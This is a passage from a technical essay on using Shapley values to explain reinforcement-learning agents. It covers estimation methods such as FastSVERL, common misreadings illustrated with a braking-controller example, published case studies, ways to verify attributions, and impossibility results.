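| 36 | at least 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

Training converged reliably, and its length barely changed as the games grew. But nobody could compare the attributions with the correct ones. The Shapley model's final loss, between 0.001 and 0.002, measures how well it fits the characteristic model's estimates, which may be wrong. The losses also look small partly because the agent chooses among 81 codes, most with a probability near zero. If the agent picks one code with certainty in each state, predicting 1/81 for every code gives a loss of about 0.012. The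 characteristic models reached about 0.004, so they had learned something, but these losses don't show whether the attributions are accurate enough to use.

A separate test varied the number of states and features independently. The number of training updates rose with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features. This is encouraging for agents with many features, although adding features usually adds states.

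In the 53-state game, the single-sample variant halved the total training updates needed to attribute action probabilities. It finished before the ordinary method had begun to train its Shapley model, and its final error matched that of a model trained on exact payoffs. It saved very few updates for attributions of expected returns, where most of the training goes into learning the returns.

The networks can keep learning, so an analyst can also train them alongside an agent whose policy is still changing. When the explanation models got one or two updates for each update of the agent, their errors rose sharply whenever the policy improved quickly. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low.

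All of these tests used discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect the approach to extend to continuous actions, and it would be simple to replace $\pi(s,x)$ with the mean action in both losses. Continuous states are a harder problem, because a replay buffer covers them only sparsely and most agents with continuous actions also observe continuous states. *ReShap* (2026) addresses agents with many features and several actions, and uses a deterministic policy's action as the payoff. FastSVERL's accuracy for a controller like the one in the braking example remains untested.

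### Choosing a method

| Features | Access to the policy | Explanations needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 15 | Can run it on any input | Any number | Exact calculation |
| More than 15 | Can run it on any input | Up to a few thousand | Leverage SHAP or paired orders |
| Any number | It consists of decision trees | Any number | TreeSHAP |
| Hundreds or more | Can inspect the network | Many, if rough values will do | DeepSHAP |
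| More than 15 | Can run it, or has its recorded outputs | Many thousands, or a changing policy | FastSVERL |

These limits are rules of thumb. With 100 background states, an exact explanation takes about 3.3 million runs of the policy for 15 features, which is manageable for a small network, and about 105 million for 20 features. Leverage SHAP with ten payoffs per feature would take about 36,000 runs for a state with 36 features. FastSVERL needed almost 2 million training updates on a game of that size before it could explain anything, so it has an advantage only when a large number of explanations are needed.

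An analyst who has only a log of the agent's states and actions can't calculate the marginal game, because that requires running the policy on combinations of readings that may not be in the log. The analyst can still estimate the conditional game with FastSVERL's characteristic model, which needs only the policy's output in recorded states.

With a sampling method, an analyst can repeat the estimate with new random draws to see how much of a difference between two features could be noise. This check doesn't work for DeepSHAP and FastSVERL, because their errors don't come mainly from sampling. The analyst can instead calculate the Shapley values for a few states with a slower method and compare the results.

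Treating related features as one player also reduces the computation. In the largest Mastermind game, the 36 features describe six guesses with six features each, so treating each guess as a player leaves only 64 coalitions. But a group's attribution may not equal the sum of its members' attributions, as in the example with two identical closing-speed sensors.

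## Reading the attributions, with published cases

People usually see an attribution as a bar in a chart or a colour on a plot, often without the average or the total beside it, and can easily misread it in several ways.

### Signs, units and cancellation

When the car ahead is close but the gap is not closing fast, the attributions of +1.375 for closeness and −1.625 for closing speed nearly cancel, leaving an action gap of −0.25 m/s². The minus sign on the closing-speed attribution means that the low closing speed makes the controller brake less than one would otherwise expect, not that the car speeds up.

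A small action gap is therefore no evidence that the features had little effect. Percentages make this harder to see. Closeness accounts for a plausible 57% of the gap when both features equal 1, but the same calculation for the state above gives −550% for closeness and 650% for closing speed. It is safer to report the attributions in the units of the action, next to the average and the total.

Reading one feature's attribution alone can mislead. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) trained a simulated car to follow speed limits on a single-lane road while saving energy. Its action is a number from −1 (strongest braking) to 1 (strongest acceleration). At one point on a test route, the average action is 0.08, and the car's velocity of 21.7 m/s has an attribution of −0.78. Together these give −0.70, which would mean braking hard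 while well below the limit of 33.3 m/s. But six other features also contribute to the action, so a reader can't tell from the velocity attribution alone whether the car braked.

The −0.78 is not an acceleration either. The car's maximum braking and acceleration vary with its condition, so the same command can have different physical effects in two states, and no fixed factor converts the attributions into m/s². To get attributions in m/s², an analyst has to convert the car's command in every state and then recalculate the Shapley values.

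### What one number per feature hides

With two features, the interaction is the part of the action gap that neither feature supplies by itself:

$$v_s(\{a,b\}) - v_s(\{a\}) - v_s(\{b\}) + v_s(\varnothing).$$

When both features equal 1, this is the 0.75 m/s² that the Shapley value splits equally between them, so it can't be seen in the attributions. The table lists it separately for all four states, in m/s².

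| $a$ | $b$ | Closeness alone | Closing speed alone | Interaction | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.75 | −1.25 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | +1.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 | +3.75 |

In the second row, the two separate effects add up to 0.5 m/s² above the average. The controller brakes below its average only because of the interaction, which is three times the size of the gap between its action and that average. A reader can't tell this from the attributions of +1.375 and −1.625.

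Two controllers can have the same attributions but respond differently to the same change. Suppose another controller brakes at $4.25a + 3.25b - 1.5$, where a negative result means that it accelerates. Like the original, it averages 2.25 m/s², and when both features equal 1, it brakes at 6 m/s² with attributions of 2.125 and 1.625. If the gap stops closing from that state, the original controller reduces its braking by 4 m/s² and this one by 3.25 m/s². The attribution of 1.625 for closing speed matches neither reduction, so a reader shouldn't use it to predict how a controller would respond to a change in closing speed.

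An analyst can report the interactions separately, but 36 features have 630 pairs, before counting larger groups. In practice, a reader will see only the few largest interactions.

Readers can also infer explanations that the attributions alone don't support. Beechey and colleagues explained an agent that plays Minesweeper on a board of 16 squares with two hidden mines. In one state, the unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for the expected return. A possible explanation is that seeing such a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it and lose. Beechey and colleagues tested this by calculating how much each square contributed to the probability that the agent opens that same square. The contributions of the unopened squares were positive, so the explanation was right, but supporting it required a second set of Shapley values for a different output.

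They were less careful in 2023, when they accidentally swapped the two coordinates' contributions in a taxi example and then interpreted the swapped numbers. They now say the discussion was not entirely incorrect but relied on a few of the marginal contributions instead of the average over all coalitions. I find this the more useful of the two examples because it shows that even people who know the method well can tell a reasonable-sounding story about the wrong numbers.

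### Averages over many states

When there are too many states to read each explanation separately, analysts need a summary. Each feature's average attribution doesn't work as a summary if the average is taken over the background states, because it is then zero, as the braking controller showed. Beechey and colleagues proved this for action probabilities, and their proof carries over to continuous actions.

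Take any coalition $C$ in the conditional game. Averaging its payoffs over every state, weighted by how often the agent visits it, gives back the overall average action $\bar\pi$. In the braking example, the payoff with only closeness known is 4 when the car ahead is close and 0.5 when it is not, and the mean of the two is 2.25. Since this holds for every coalition, each marginal contribution averages to

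$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[v_s(C \cup \{i\}) - v_s(C)\big] = \bar\pi - \bar\pi = 0,$$

and a Shapley value is a weighted sum of such contributions. Beechey and colleagues say that the result follows from efficiency. But efficiency only makes the features' averages add up to zero, which would allow +1 for one feature and −1 for another. Their proof relies on averaging the conditional expectations, as above, and that is what makes each average zero.

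The marginal game has the same property when the explained states and the background states come from the same distribution, though for a different reason. Swapping the explained state and the background state reverses the sign of each attribution, so the attributions cancel over all pairs of states. For example, closeness and closing speed get 3.5 and 2.5 when the analyst explains the state where both equal 1 against the clear road, and −3.5 and −2.5 when the analyst explains the clear road against that state.

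Signed attributions generally stop cancelling in the average when the explained states and the background states have different distributions. If the analyst explains all four states against the clear road, closeness averages 1.375 m/s² and closing speed averages 0.875 m/s². These add up to 2.25 m/s², the amount by which the controller's average braking exceeds its braking on a clear road. The analyst can also keep the signs by averaging over only some of the states. Over those with a close car, closeness averages +1.75 m/s² against the usual background.

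Most users instead drop the signs and average the absolute values, which gives 1.75 for closeness and 1.25 for closing speed. This is a fair way to rank the two features, but much of what made the attributions informative is gone:

- The numbers no longer divide anything. They total 3, while the average size of the action gap is 1.875.
- The direction is lost, so a reader can't tell whether a close car raises or lowers the braking.
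- Interactions can vanish entirely. A controller that brakes at $3.5a + 2.5b - 0.75$ has none, and it has the same two averages.

Rare features are a more serious problem for anyone concerned with safety. Suppose the controller also has an obstacle sensor that triggers in 1% of states, independently of the other features, and adds 8 m/s² of braking. Its attribution is 7.92 when it triggers and −0.08 when it doesn't, so its average absolute value is about 0.16. A ranking by that average would place the sensor that stops the car in an emergency far below closing speed. A chart that shows each feature's largest attribution, or every individual value as a point, would reveal the sensor's large effect.

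### Plots over a trajectory

Plotting the attributions along a single run preserves their signs and the rare events. Liessner and colleagues designed a diagram for this, with nine panels stacked above a common axis, the distance along the route. One of the top two panels shows the car's speed against the limit, and the other shows the agent's action. The remaining seven each show one observed feature. The colour of a feature's curve at any point gives its attribution there, on a scale from blue through grey to red that covers the full range of the action. A reader can follow a feature and its effect together, which is hard with separate bar charts.

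Suppose the braking controller catches up quickly with a distant car, gets close to it and then matches its speed. The attribution of closeness goes from −2.125 to +2.125 and then to +1.375. The last change happens because the gap has stopped closing, while the car ahead stays close. In the diagram, the curve for closeness would stay flat at that point but change colour. Whenever this happens, another feature has altered the effect of the one plotted.

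The background matters as much here as it does for a single state. Liessner and colleagues built their explainer from the trained network and the states of the test run, so the run supplied both the states to explain and the background for comparison. The car observes up to two upcoming speed limits within 150 m. The run never had two changes that close together, so the distance to the second limit stayed at 150 m throughout. Because that distance never varied, its attribution had to be zero and its panel grey, whether or not the network would respond to a second speed limit on another road.

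For the same reason, the value of the second upcoming limit was always a copy of the first. As with the warning light, how credit divides between the two identical readings depends on the choice of game, so their colours are hard to interpret separately. Liessner and colleagues do not name the SHAP variant when they describe the calculation, but the work they cite there suggests DeepSHAP. They sensibly chose recorded states because random inputs might produce combinations of readings that the agent had never met in training. But the marginal game that DeepSHAP approximates reintroduces such combinations, for instance by pairing the speed at one moment with the speed limit at another.

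A plot of attributions over time doesn't explain how a situation developed, because each moment has its own game, which takes the current observation as given. If the controller brakes hard because the gap is closing fast, the attributions don't show whether the gap is closing fast because the controller braked too late a moment earlier. The controller in Liessner and colleagues' study observes the car's previous acceleration, so some of the credit for each action goes to the result of the action before it.

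### Early applications

The longitudinal-control study and the lever study are among the early applications, from about 2019 to 2022. These applications are best read as demonstrations that the calculation can run on a trained agent. Their descriptions often leave out details needed to interpret the numbers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) studied agents that choose which traffic lights turn green, including at roundabouts with signals at the entries and on the circle. According to Beechey and colleagues, they used the marginal game to attribute the probability of each option to the features. Liessner and colleagues report that SHAP gave some insight into the policy, but that overfitting and unintuitive explanations remained problems. Without a stated background, it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from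 the agent. If a queue of ten cars raises the probability of a green light by 0.2, a reader needs to know whether that is relative to rush hour or to an average over the whole day.

In *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) also explained a traffic signal controller, in this case an agent trained by deep Q-learning. Such an agent estimates the expected return of each option and normally picks the one with the highest estimate. They say their approach explains the policy by showing the impact of each feature on each action. Beechey and colleagues count it among the studies that explain a value function, so the attributions may not show why the agent chose an option. Schreiber and colleagues also report a 21.49% improvement in travel time, which measures the controller's performance rather than the quality of its explanations.

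In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Nabil and Song (2020) trained a network to fly a quadrotor between obstacles to a goal. The network's inputs are a depth image and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle to the goal, two speeds and a turning rate. Ten times a second, it outputs commands for horizontal speed, vertical speed and turning. In simulation, it reached the goal without a collision in about 75% of flights. The researchers used DeepSHAP to produce pictures and short texts for non-experts, and summaries that might help experts diagnose the network. They judged the explanations useful and reasonable.

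He et al. define the payoff as in the conditional game but calculate the attributions with DeepSHAP, so the attributions belong to a different game from the one they define. Their example of a typical question is why the drone turned right instead of left at an obstacle. Attributions relative to an average answer this only if the reference consists of states in which the drone turned left. Adding up the attributions of a depth image's pixels could also make the whole image look unimportant, because an obstacle on one side and open space on the other could have large attributions of opposite sign that cancel.

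Beechey and colleagues list a 2021 study of ship docking by Løver and others among those that apply SHAP to a policy. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) instead approximates the network with a linear model tree, which divides the states into regions and uses a linear function in each. The tree runs alongside the network in a simulated vessel and supplies attributions in real time. The paper also considers who will read the attributions, which is unusual, and proposes one display for developers and another for the ship's crew. The attributions describe the tree, so they can be wrong about the network wherever the two differ.

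### From Shapley vectors to readable policies

A list of attributions for each state still leaves a reader to work out the policy's general rule. Li, Siddique and Cao proposed a way to extract the rule in 2025 with a method called SILVER. It treats the attributions in a state as a point in space, the state's Shapley vector, and looks for the borders between groups of points:

1. Calculate the Shapley vector of every recorded state.
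2. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the vector that is most nearly the same distance from both centres.
4. Look up the states these vectors came from, and fit a simple formula to them.

The original SILVER was limited to agents with two actions, such as the left and right pushes that balance a pole on a cart. It labeled each border state with an action inferred from the nearest clusters. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended it to more actions by running the policy in each border state and using the resulting action as the label. Qian and Zhao then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which estimates a probability for each action.

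The new labels are correct, but the border states still come from the clusters, and the clusters need not correspond to actions. For example, the three-option braking controller coasts (0), brakes gently (1) or brakes hard (2). The Shapley vectors of its four states are (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), the corners of a square. The two states with gentle braking, where exactly one feature equals 1, lie at opposite corners because the controller brakes gently for opposite reasons in them. Three compact clusters would have to join two neighbouring corners, which always have different actions. Shapley vectors group states by the reasons for an action, which can be interesting in itself, but it is the wrong grouping for finding where the action changes.

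Qian and Zhao tested the method on two Atari video games with agents from three standard training algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. They used one border state per pair of actions, which gave 36 states for *Ms. Pac-Man* (9 actions) and 153 for *Road Runner* (18 actions). These states represented everything the agents did in 1,000 recorded episodes. Decision trees generally did best, and the tree for the PPO agent in *Ms. Pac-Man* scored slightly higher than the agent. However, closer agreement with the agent did not always bring a higher score. One logistic regression chose the same action as its agent in 82.9% of states and played badly, while a tree that agreed with its agent in only 54.7% of states outscored it.

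*ReShap* drops the border states. It fits the simple models to every recorded state and the action the agent took there, and calculates Shapley values only to describe which features the agent relies on. The readable policy would be the same without them, so the paper's results are evidence about copying an agent with a tree or a regression, but not evidence for Shapley values.

The table shows the return of each simple model as a percentage of the original agent's return.

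| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| *Road Runner* | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| *Road Runner* | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| *Lunar Lander* | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| *Lunar Lander* | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| *Lunar Lander* | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

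The A2C agents are missing for the Atari games because each took a single action throughout. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent chose the same move in all 173,506 recorded states. Its average absolute attributions were negligible, as they should be when an agent's action never differs from its average action.

Linear regression fails because it predicts the number of an action, and the numbers have no meaningful order. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft softly, action 2 fires the main engine and action 3 fires the right one. The formula for the PPO agent includes −2.69 times the vertical velocity. In one worked example, the craft descends at 0.17 and the formula gives 2.02, which rounds to the main engine. If the craft descended at 0.55 with everything else unchanged, the formula would give 3.04, which rounds to the right engine, even though the craft would need the main engine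 more to slow its fall.

The logistic regression achieved 198.4% of the DQN agent's return but agreed with the agent in 73.0% of states, compared with 78.0% for the tree, so a good policy is not necessarily a good explanation. *ReShap* uses return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one, which makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent. For understanding the agent, I think agreement should come first, because a model with about twice the agent's return is evidently doing something different.

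Readable rules that perform similarly can still weight the same variables differently. *ReShap* and SILVER performed comparably at balancing the pole, but for the PPO agent, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and its rate of rotation equal weight, while *ReShap*'s gives the angle about 6.5 times as much weight as the rate. Readers of the two formulas would therefore form different ideas of what the agent attends to.

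Readability also depends on the features. In the Atari games, a network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and neither these numbers nor their attributions have a meaning a person could name. A tree whose first split tests whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81 is simple but uninformative. *Lunar Lander* has eight physical features, so its attributions are easy to read. Vertical velocity has the largest attribution for all three agents, followed by altitude for two and horizontal position for the third.

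## Checking whether an attribution is right and useful

An attribution can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. The software may miscalculate the Shapley value. The value may be correct but not support the conclusion someone draws from it. Even a sound conclusion may not help the person who reads it.

### Checking the number

The checks below take the analyst's choice of output, background states and treatment of hidden features as given. They can show that the software wrongly calculated the game defined by these choices, but not that the analyst chose the wrong game.

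The quickest check is to compare the sum of the attributions with the action gap. The analyst should calculate the gap separately, by subtracting the policy's average action over the background states from its action in the explained state. A mismatch can mean that the software averaged over different states from those in the report, or that it compared the applied braking with the average commanded braking.

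Attributions that sum to the difference between the action and the average action are only weakly supported by that match, because many estimators force it, including KernelSHAP and the FastSVERL models of Beechey and Şimşek. In the braking example, attributions of 0 and 3.75 m/s² for closeness and closing speed would pass this check, although the correct values are 2.125 and 1.625 m/s². The gap between the required total and the sum of FastSVERL's attributions before correction doesn't measure their error either. Even a perfectly trained model would leave a gap of 0.75 m/s² in this example.

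Next, the analyst can repeat the calculation with new random seeds, redrawing both the coalitions and the background states. The spread of the results shows whether the 0.5 m/s² difference between closeness and closing speed could be noise. Repetition does not reveal an error that occurs in every run. For example, DeepSHAP always returns 1.33 and 0.67 for the single-unit network described earlier, but the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. With FastSVERL, the analyst has to retrain the explanation models to see any variation, and models trained on the same outdated replay buffer may all produce the same wrong values.

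Adding a random feature can catch some of these shared errors. The analyst attaches a random number to every state and discards it before running the policy, so the agent doesn't change. The number is unrelated to everything else, so its correct attribution is zero in all three games.

Suppose an analyst calculates the conditional game by looking up recorded states that match the known features exactly. Every record has a different random number, so once that number is known, the only match is the explained state and the payoff jumps to 6 m/s². The random number then gets 2 m/s², closeness gets 1 and closing speed gets 0.75. These add up to 3.75, and repeating the calculation on the same records gives the same result, so only the third check detects the fault. But because the random number is independent of the other features, this check doesn't show whether the software handles related features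 correctly. It would also miss a swap between two real features.

Running the software on a policy with a known formula tests whether it correctly divides the difference from the average action among the features. The analyst replaces the agent with the braking controller, leaves the rest of the software unchanged and checks that the attributions are 2.125 and 1.625. The formula should treat its features differently, because if the controller braked at $a + b$, swapping the features' labels would not change the result. Adding the warning light also shows whether the software uses the marginal or the conditional game, because policy A's light gets 0 in the first and 0.75 in the second.

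Software that handles three features correctly may still be inaccurate for a neural network with 36. A better test uses a formula with as many features as the agent and interactions of similar strength. To check the agent's own attributions, the analyst can calculate them exactly for a few states if there are few enough features, or use a slower method.

### Attributions and the effects of changes

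A correct attribution is the answer to one particular question. In the braking example, three similar questions about closing speed have different answers when both features equal 1.

| Question | Calculation | Answer (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the action gap goes to closing speed? | Shapley value | 1.625 |
| How much less would the controller brake if $b$ were 0? | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| How much less would it brake on average if $b$ came from a random background state? | 6 − (6 + 2) / 2 | 2 |

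Readers can also misread the sign of an attribution. When the car ahead is close but the gap is not closing fast, closing speed has an attribution of −1.625 because its current value is below average. Changing $b$ from 0 to 1 raises the braking from 2 to 6 m/s², so the negative sign does not mean that a higher closing speed would reduce the braking further.

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people may read both into them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. Even a value of exactly zero doesn't justify that conclusion, because positive and negative contributions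 can cancel.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such errors are possible for any attribution method that is complete (satisfies efficiency) and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The marginal game and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. The conditional game isn't linear in this sense when features are related, because it can credit a warning light that the policy ignores. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the conditional game with related features.

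Suppose a controller observes only the closing speed $v$, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 m/s. Because speed is the only feature, its attribution is the whole action gap. The table shows the attributions for four controllers at $v = 5$.

| Braking rule (m/s²) | Braking at $v = 5$ | Average braking | Attribution | Effect of a slightly higher $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6v$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | Brakes harder |
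| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| $6 - 0.6v$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | Brakes less |
| $0.6v$, plus 5 when $v > 8$ | 3 | 4 | −1 | Brakes harder |

The first three controllers have the same attribution but respond differently. The first and last respond identically near 5 m/s, but their attributions differ because of what the last one does above 8 m/s. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the explained state and any attribution value, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one that has both.

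They then treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. Specificity is the user's probability of correctly answering "raises", in the worst case among all models for which that is true. Sensitivity is the same for "lowers". For any way of deciding from the attribution alone,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

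A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its explained value, and some background values must lie outside the neighbourhood. The braking controller's yes-or-no features don't meet this condition, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must include those that behave in the specified way near the explained state and are piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks with the ReLU activation function can represent such models.

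The theorem does not apply to linear models. If the user knows that a policy is linear, they can find its exact slope for a feature by dividing the feature's marginal attribution by the feature's distance from its average, unless that distance is zero. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so it does not establish how often attributions mislead people about trained policies.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on this, one of which is a calculation for the simple models $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input being explained is $x = 1$. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models if the background average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. As printed, that condition is too weak. With $n = 2$ and 0.9 as the only background value, the signs differ for less than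 1% of the models. The stated range holds if the background values of $x$ also average zero.

The other is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks and explained 20 examples. To find the true effect of a feature, they made 20 copies of the example and shifted that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then used the attributions to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The model's slope and two other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

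The first of these tasks was unnecessarily hard for SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted an increase whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its average. If features fell above and below their averages equally often, that rule would do no better than guessing even for a linear model, as the negative attribution of closing speed illustrates. Their results fit this explanation, because Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, which no value can fall below, than when it was the mean. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using the sign and size of attributions in this way, a common practice for which they cite published examples. It is weaker evidence that attributions contain no useful information about trained networks.

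Their remedy is to run the model repeatedly on nearby inputs. In one example, a user wants to know whether any of ten pixels affects a model whose output never changes by more than its inputs do. About 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% with over 90% probability and would never report one that wasn't there. That is fewer than the roughly 36,000 needed for a Leverage SHAP estimate with 36 features, although the two tasks differ in size. A single run of a deterministic policy is enough to answer a question about one specific change to a known state.

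### Counterexamples from formal explanations

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva criticise a different inference, that a feature with a larger Shapley value is more important for the output. They judge importance by relevance, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes possible conflicts between relevance and Shapley values, including cases where a relevant feature has a value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

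*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* includes a function of four inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 0 when they are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Fixing the first and second inputs guarantees that output, and so does fixing the second and fourth. The third input is in neither pair, so it is irrelevant. The exact Shapley values are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0, so the irrelevant third input has a nonzero value while the relevant fourth has a value of zero. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game*, an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

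*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a simpler case with a numerical output, which can be restated as a controller. The controller brakes at 1 m/s² whenever feature 1 equals 1. When feature 1 equals 0, it brakes at 2 m/s² if feature 2 equals 1 and accelerates at 2 m/s² if feature 2 equals 0. All four combinations are equally likely, so the average action is braking at 0.5 m/s². When both features equal 1, the payoffs are as follows.

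| Known features | Payoff (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| both | 1 |

Feature 1 alone guarantees the action, but its attribution is 0 because it adds 0.5 m/s² when it becomes known first and subtracts 0.5 m/s² when it becomes known second. Feature 2 gets the entire gap of 0.5 m/s², even though it makes no difference once feature 1 is known. An analyst who reported feature 1's two contributions as well as their average would not mistakenly call it unimportant.

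These examples use exact Shapley values and assume independent features, with every combination equally likely, so neither better estimation nor switching between the marginal and conditional games would change the results. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, but not how often trained policies resemble them. The definition of relevance is also demanding for an agent, because it counts every combination of feature values, including ones the agent may never meet. Whether the axioms suit explanation is disputed, but the examples show that a Shapley value of zero does not rule out a feature's influence on an action.

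Several proposed repairs keep the Shapley formula but change the payoffs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, first decide whether two outputs are similar. For a numerical output, this means that they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance:

$$\sigma(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ |\pi(x) - \pi(s)| \le \delta, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The payoff then depends on whether the known features keep the output similar, not on the expected output. One version assigns a coalition 1 if it guarantees a similar output and 0 otherwise, much as the parliament game does for coalitions that can pass a motion. In the last example, with a tolerance of zero, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0, which corrects the problem.

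But this game no longer divides the action gap. In the original braking example, its results also depend heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance (m/s²) | Actions similar to 6 m/s² | Closeness | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 and 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 2 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A mechanic might use such scores to find out which readings guarantee hard braking, if "hard" has an agreed limit, but couldn't use them to find out how much of the extra 3.75 m/s² came from each reading. Létoffé and colleagues also propose a small change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the faults without slowing it much. Marques-Silva and colleagues present a new tool, nuSHAP, which estimates the repaired scores, but they describe their experimental results as preliminary.

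### Changing what the agent observes

If an attribution suggests a claim about what an agent would do, the analyst can test the claim by changing an observation and rerunning the policy. For example, to test whether the braking controller relies on the warning light, the analyst can switch only the light from on to off. Policy A still brakes at 6 m/s², but policy B's braking falls to 2 m/s². The test distinguishes the two policies even though they act alike on the road and have the same conditional attributions.

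The analyst should write down the expected result before running the test, because otherwise almost any change could seem to confirm the claim. The meaning of the result also depends on what the analyst changes. Overwriting the light's input tests the policy, while slowing the car's approach in a simulator changes both the closing speed and the light. To test a claim about collisions or returns, the analyst must run the rest of the episode, because a different action leads to different later observations.

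Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims about Atari agents by altering the games. The claims came from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network, rather than from Shapley values. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, highlighting around a gap in the bricks had suggested that agents understood the value of tunnelling through the wall. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks so that the gap was on the other side. The highlighting did not consistently follow the gap, which counts against the claim. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those by experiment.

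In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues checked their interpretation by using further Shapley values instead of changing an observation. Each unopened square contributed positively to the agent opening that square. They took this as support for the idea that seeing a mined square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the rules of the game prevent a negative result. The agent can open only unopened squares, so the probability $\pi(S,k)$ of opening square $k$ is zero in every state where $k$ is already open. For any set $C$ of other known squares, therefore,

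$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,k) \mid S_C = s_C,\ k \text{ unopened}\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,k) \mid S_C = s_C\big]}{P\big(k \text{ unopened} \mid S_C = s_C\big)} \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,k) \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

Learning that a square is unopened can never reduce the expected probability of opening it, so the same check would have supported the interpretation for any agent that followed the rules. A stricter test would hide the square from the agent in that state and measure whether it then opened the mine less often, as it should if the interpretation is right.

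In the Taxi task, an agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and delivers the passenger to a destination. The features are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The two coordinates are swapped in the 2023 paper, and the first three numerical checks would not catch this error. A test policy with a known formula could have caught it, if its results had gone through the same labelling steps.

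In the corrected version, the taxi is driving south to collect the passenger. The passenger's location contributes most to that action. The two coordinates contribute about equally to it, but the horizontal one contributes more to the expected return. The destination slightly reduces the probability of driving south. Beechey and colleagues suggest that an agent might head for the destination too early if it knew the destination but not the passenger's location.

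An analyst can test this suggestion using the payoffs. If it is right, revealing the destination should lower the probability of driving south when the passenger's location is hidden, and lower it less, or not at all, when that location is already known. Calculating the exact Shapley values already requires these payoffs, so the test needs no extra runs of the policy.

### Testing explanations on people

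Beechey and colleagues leave user studies of SVERL to future work, along with tools for presenting the attributions and teaching people to read them. The researchers who explained the drone's and the robot arm's actions judged the explanations themselves. Evidence from people given Shapley explanations of prediction models is therefore relevant, although they were not trying to understand a sequence of actions.

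Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked 159 people with basic knowledge of explainable machine learning to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct, sometimes with a SHAP explanation and sometimes without. The explanations influenced how participants reached their decisions, but the study found no significant difference in performance. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

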